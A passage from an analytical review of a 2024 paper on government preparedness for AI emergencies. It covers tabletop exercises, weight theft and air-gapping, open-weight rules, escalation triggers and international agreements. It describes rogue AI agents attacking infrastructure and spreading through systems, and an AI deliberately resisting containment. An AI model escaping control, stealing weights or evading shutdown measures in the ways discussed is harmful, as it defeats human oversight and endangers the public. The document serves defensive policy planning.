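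*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", the exercise most like a loss-of-control emergency. The researchers ran it four times from spring 2025, for two hours each time. Participants played the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The participants first learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

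The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the incident as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, yet it might have to choose before it knew who or what was responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to find that out.

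Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But in all four runs they doubted the government could shut down many machines at once. They did not know which systems were most at risk, private companies owned most of them, and many might have come from abroad. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed. They also said the United States had neither thought through a response plan nor built the capabilities for one.

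Smith and colleagues had notetakers listen for capabilities and playbooks that participants wanted, so a list of missing playbooks was a likely result. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials or staff, although everyone in the fourth run was. The conflict between responses is the stronger finding, because it came from the participants' own reasoning about what each culprit would require. The runs had no plan to test, so they could not show that one would have helped. RAND intends to give later groups prepared playbooks to criticise, which would be closer to the drills Wasil and co-authors have in mind.

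### Weights that nobody can recall

Every step in the 48-hour list assumes that the model is still under its developer's control, but someone could steal it quickly. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, for example, takes up two terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and a thief could send it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, possibly before the experts had met. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat protecting the weights as a precondition for most other responses, and want that protection in place before a developer builds a sufficiently capable system.

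If intelligence agencies expected a theft of model weights, the government could order a lockdown of the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker, or disrupt the attacker's computers first. For permanent protection, the paper suggests requiring companies to keep the most capable models, especially those that could automate AI research, in an air-gapped data centre, with no connection to outside networks. This would prevent theft over the internet, but an employee could still copy the weights to a portable drive, so the authors also recommend insider-threat programmes. In a national laboratory, they would add security clearances and strict limits on access. They also want the United States to announce that it considers any attempt to steal such weights a threat to its national security.

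An air-gap rule would be hard to apply because companies sell access to their best models over the internet. A company cannot air-gap a model and also serve it to customers, so the rule would force it to choose between security and revenue. The rule is more realistic for models that a company keeps for its own research, which are also the ones a rival state would most want. Even then, someone from outside would have to check the air gap, since OpenAI mistakenly believed in July 2026 that its test environment was isolated.

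### Models that anyone can download

The paper proposes that the government either forbid the release of open-weight models that pose credible national security risks or require developers to make a safety case before releasing them. In a safety case, the developer presents evidence that the risks are below an acceptable level. To limit the burden, the rule would cover only models that were trained with a great deal of computing power or that have particular dangerous capabilities.

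In a safety case for an open model, the developer would have to show that the model adds little to what a malicious person could already do, even with every safeguard removed. As the biological weapons scenario illustrates, the developer could not rely on safeguards.

A US rule would not stop Chinese companies from publishing powerful open-weight models, and someone who wanted a biological weapon could download one of those instead. Restricting an American model for capabilities that are already available for download would handicap American developers without improving safety. But where an American model is ahead, the rule gives the country time to prepare. If comparable Chinese models would follow in six months, the country could use those months to improve checks on purchases of dangerous biological materials, for example. The safety case should therefore compare a new model with the best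 one already available, whatever its origin.

The objection also shows that prevention cannot be the whole policy. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's "Viral Uplift" exercises, in which 119 participants in ten runs faced a pandemic from an AI-designed virus that had escaped by accident. Participants debated whether to restrict models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would work just as well if the virus came from a Chinese model or was made without AI.

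### Nationalisation and an agreement with China

Wasil and colleagues say that their account of the weeks and years after an emergency is speculative. They expect the government would judge a system capable of an intelligence explosion too dangerous for private companies and would probably nationalise its development. The government would then seek an agreement with China. If China was willing and each side could verify that the other complied, a treaty could limit the most dangerous development, perhaps with one international project to continue it cautiously. Otherwise, the United States would run its own project and try to deny China computing power and technical knowledge. Wasil and colleagues warn that the resulting race could leave scientists too little time to make the systems safe.

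Nationalisation would end the race between American companies and bring military-grade security. But it would take time, and the fast version of the runaway scenario lasts only days. The government could improvise a halt but could hardly improvise a national laboratory, so the paper suggests designing one in advance. Such a laboratory would also give a few officials control of an extremely powerful system. The paper discusses the danger of a company using such a system to overpower the government, but not what a government might do with it.

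For the design of an international project, "AI Emergency Preparedness" refers readers to a 1946 report on the control of atomic energy that Robert Oppenheimer co-wrote. The report is an awkward precedent for the treaty, because the United States turned it into a proposal to the United Nations and the Soviet Union rejected it. Verification would also require a government to first be able to list its own large computing clusters, since it would otherwise have little to offer foreign inspectors.

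Smaller steps would be useful even without a treaty. The paper recommends unofficial talks between experts, agreed red lines, and a way to warn other countries quickly. In all four runs of "Robot Insurgency", participants also wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up in advance.

In the paper, the choice between agreement and rivalry depends largely on whether China would cooperate. Another RAND exercise, "Two Moonshots", suggests that American officials might not agree among themselves. In six runs, participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within a year, and then that a US company claimed to have achieved it first. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried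 most about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Their preferences depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to succeed would keep a lasting advantage, and participants wanted the government to be able to assess that quickly.

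## How later work received the paper

*AI Emergency Preparedness* has reached readers mainly through teaching and research. BlueDot Impact included a narrated version in the podcast for its AI Safety Fundamentals courses. Someone there evidently thought the paper would be useful to students, but the recording doesn't show how many people have listened.

At least three later research works cite the paper. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses it most. It draws on the paper, among other sources, for a list of things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, and criticises the paper's approach to scenarios. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites the paper for the point that detection is critical, but leaves detection out of its own framework. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the Institute for AI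 Policy and Strategy and republished by the Institute for Law & AI, cites the paper in its first footnote to support the statement that an AI-related national security crisis is becoming more likely. This citation is odd because Wasil and colleagues decline to estimate likelihoods and argue only that such a crisis is plausible enough to prepare for.

The paper's influence on government is much harder to establish. Some of its recommendations now exist in some form, including a high-level task force and official guidance for developers to run drills. But officials may have acted without reading the paper, since other groups were recommending similar things by 2025 and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave them a more obvious reason to act.

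### Deciding what counts as an emergency

Wasil and colleagues wanted emergency plans to have triggers, but did not work any out. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, explain why this is difficult. Their report for RAND covers detection, escalation and containment, which resemble the 2024 paper's three stages. Cybersecurity planners use a similar sequence, so the report did not necessarily borrow it from the paper. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Setting triggers is therefore partly a scientific problem, which a new government office could not solve just by writing a plan. The report also gives developers more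 to do than the 2024 paper does. Developers would set their own escalation protocols and train staff to follow them.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop, then divided them into three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the economic threshold the Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The July 2026 break-in would probably count as a deviation, since the immediate damage was limited. The scale would help an official judge an incident whose consequences are already visible, but it would help much less with runaway research, where Wasil and colleagues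 want the government to act before anyone has been harmed.

Another approach is to test triggers on past incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases met the standard for escalation, two produced a lower-level alert, and three were discarded, including one in which people had failed to escalate a credible warning. These ten cases, chosen by the researchers, reveal particular faults but cannot show how often such criteria would fail in general.

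Gomez and colleagues found a fault in California's law that bears on the paper's theft scenario. Under the law, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer that discovered a foreign state had copied its weights might therefore have no duty to report this under that provision until someone used the weights to cause harm. Under the researchers' own criteria, the theft alone would be enough to count as an incident.

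### People, authority and a model already loose

The paper's plan for the first 48 hours includes a meeting of AI and national security experts. *Building AI Surge Capacity* examines how the government would bring in the AI experts, most of whom work outside it. It draws on interviews with practitioners in government, industry, universities and non-profit organisations, and describes seven possible crises, two of them in depth. It reports that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to over a year. At the tenfold research speed in the first scenario of *AI Emergency Preparedness*, two and a half years' worth of normal progress would occur during three months of hiring.

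The rules also exclude many of the people the government would want. One hiring route lets agencies share the cost of borrowed staff, but it does not cover staff from for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Another admits company employees but forbids them to do work that regular agency staff already do. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens, so they cannot get clearances, and many others hold shares that would create conflicts of interest. Officials could therefore hold a meeting within 48 hours, but only with experts who already had clearances or could help without seeing classified information. The institute's most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps, whose members would be vetted in advance, train together and join the government for short periods in a crisis. A cheaper option is to keep outside experts on retainer. Both proposals are more specific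 than the 2024 paper's call for more expertise.

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, focus more on who would be in charge. Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, they argue that the government needs situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. The first and third roughly match the 2024 paper's detection and response. Their addition is policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly when a risk materialises. For example, they want officials to draft a plan now for compulsory information sharing and testing, and to use it if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. They consider the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation, but one that leaves open who would have the authority to carry out its measures. They wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI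 Safety Institute, to be the lead agency on AI risks. The administration instead put its later task force under the director of national intelligence.

Gruetzemacher addresses a situation the 2024 paper hardly plans for, in which an AI system is already operating outside anyone's control. He distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the first kind, the government would contain the system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. It would then eliminate the threat before restoring anything, since otherwise the system could start again. If the AI was deliberately resisting, officials would escalate their response step by step. If the cause was accidental, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people could follow, automatic circuit breakers would act first, like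 those that halt trading on stock exchanges.

No response plan can help once regaining control is impossible, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to make such incidents less likely. Robots, for instance, could need regular cryptographic permission from hardware that people control, and power plants could keep physical shutdown switches that no cyberattack can bypass. He also wants food and medicine supplies to withstand a shutdown, because leaders will be more willing to order one if they know people will not starve.

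This is a useful extension of the paper, but to use it an official would have to know which kind of incident was under way. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell an accidental incident from an adversarial one. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, participants' advice changed completely depending on who or what they blamed. A mistake would be very harmful, since his most extreme measures include shutting down power and accepting catastrophic collateral damage.

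*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) is a parallel study of China. It does not cite the 2024 paper, but it does cite another paper Wasil co-wrote, on American and Chinese views of extreme AI risks. China has already included AI in its national emergency planning, a step the 2024 paper recommended to the United States. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

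China divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. To strengthen the first two phases, Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to particular safeguards if its model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Regulators would ensure that each company had such thresholds but leave the company to set them. Voluntary policies have a discouraging record. The researchers report that eight of the twenty companies that promised safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit have not published them. In February 2026, Anthropic, which published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate.

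### The choice of scenarios

The main published criticism of the 2024 paper comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who object to preparedness work that relies on hand-picked scenarios. A poor selection can distort everything planners derive from it. For example, twelve of the fifteen National Planning Scenarios that the US government once used were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

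Their alternative is to choose three yes-or-no features for each class of threat, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. They then rate each government capability against each scenario, considering whether it would help, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might do to others. This method gives priority to capabilities that help in many scenarios and do little harm, without requiring anyone to estimate how likely each scenario is.

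This method would produce the ranking that Wasil and colleagues did not attempt. In a pilot, coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules, which would favour the paper's proposals for clearer agency roles and international communication. But the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the results as tentative.

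In one of their criticisms, Mengesha and colleagues wrongly say that the 2024 paper covers one class of threat in depth and does not address the rest. Its three main scenarios concern different threats, and a shorter scenario about a company coup fits their own category of power concentration.

A stronger, narrower objection, which they do not make, is that all three main scenarios begin inside a single leading AI company. Interviews and resident inspectors look like excellent remedies in such a scenario. But if the emergency began with a Chinese open-weight model, or with thousands of agents from different companies interacting badly, American inspectors might see nothing unusual, and the first warning would probably come from a hospital or a network operator.

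### The evidence behind the recommendations

The later works do not examine the paper's evidence, but several use methods that could have added to it. The paper relied on scenarios and public documents, which could not establish how officials would behave. Asking junior officials, in interviews like those for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, could have tested the paper's claim that they would not know whom to call. An exercise like RAND's could have shown whether senior officials would dismiss a warning about faster research.

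The paper also gives no cost estimates, although some would have been easy to make. If the government interviewed ten researchers at each of five developers every month, it would hold 600 interviews a year. If each interview took two officials four hours, including preparation and notes, the programme would need 4,800 hours, or about three full-time staff. Resident inspectors would cost several times as much, and a secure national laboratory vastly more. The paper's summary numbers its ten recommendations but does not rank them by priority, so an official with money for only three would not know which to choose. On cost alone, interviews, a hotline and a drill would be sensible choices.

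### The claim about innovation

Whether the government can invest in preparedness "without affecting innovation", as Wasil and colleagues claim, depends on what each measure would require of companies.

| Measure in the paper | What companies would have to do | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, preparedness office, briefings, drills, clearer agency roles | Little or nothing | Yes |
| Regular interviews | Give up a few hours of researchers' time each month | Very nearly |
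| Resident inspectors | Open meetings and confidential information to the government | Mostly, if inspectors only observe |
| Plans with triggers | Nothing until a model meets a trigger | Mostly, though the prospect of a halt could affect investment |
| Air-gapped data centres for the most capable models | Stop serving those models over the internet | No |
| A ban or a safety case for some open-weight releases | Delay or cancel a release | No |
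| Emergency halt, nationalisation, international limits | Stop the work or hand it over | No |

The claim therefore holds for measures that only build government capacity, and roughly holds for those that let officials see what companies are doing. It does not hold for measures that restrict what companies may build, sell or publish. These restrictions include most of the measures that would stop a threat, while the other measures would mostly help officials learn of one and organise themselves.

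No published criticism of the 2024 paper seems to raise the costs of preparedness, but Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a similar point about preparedness in general. He argues that everyone shares the benefits, while the costs fall on those who have to slow development, limit deployment or pay for standby capacity. He expects these companies to resist and to hope that others will bear the cost. A government that expected preparedness to cost nothing would be poorly equipped to handle that resistance.

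Wasil and colleagues would probably reply that their scenarios are "merely illustrative", as they say in a footnote, and that constraints such as their rule on open releases would apply to few models. They could add that nationalisation is mainly their guess at what a government would do after an emergency. This last point is fair, although they also suggest that officials begin designing a national project. The first reply is weaker, because their recommendations come from the scenarios. The number of models covered is also a poor measure of the effect on innovation, since those few are likely to include the most advanced ones.

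Egan and colleagues suggest a better defence. They argue that a catastrophic AI incident could turn the public against the technology, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades. On this view, some constraints could give the country more innovation in the long run. Suppose a rule delays the industry's progress by one month every year, and an AI disaster would delay it by ten years. Counting only progress, the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a disaster by at least 1 in 120, or about 0.8 percentage points. But this argument requires at least a rough estimate of the probabilities.
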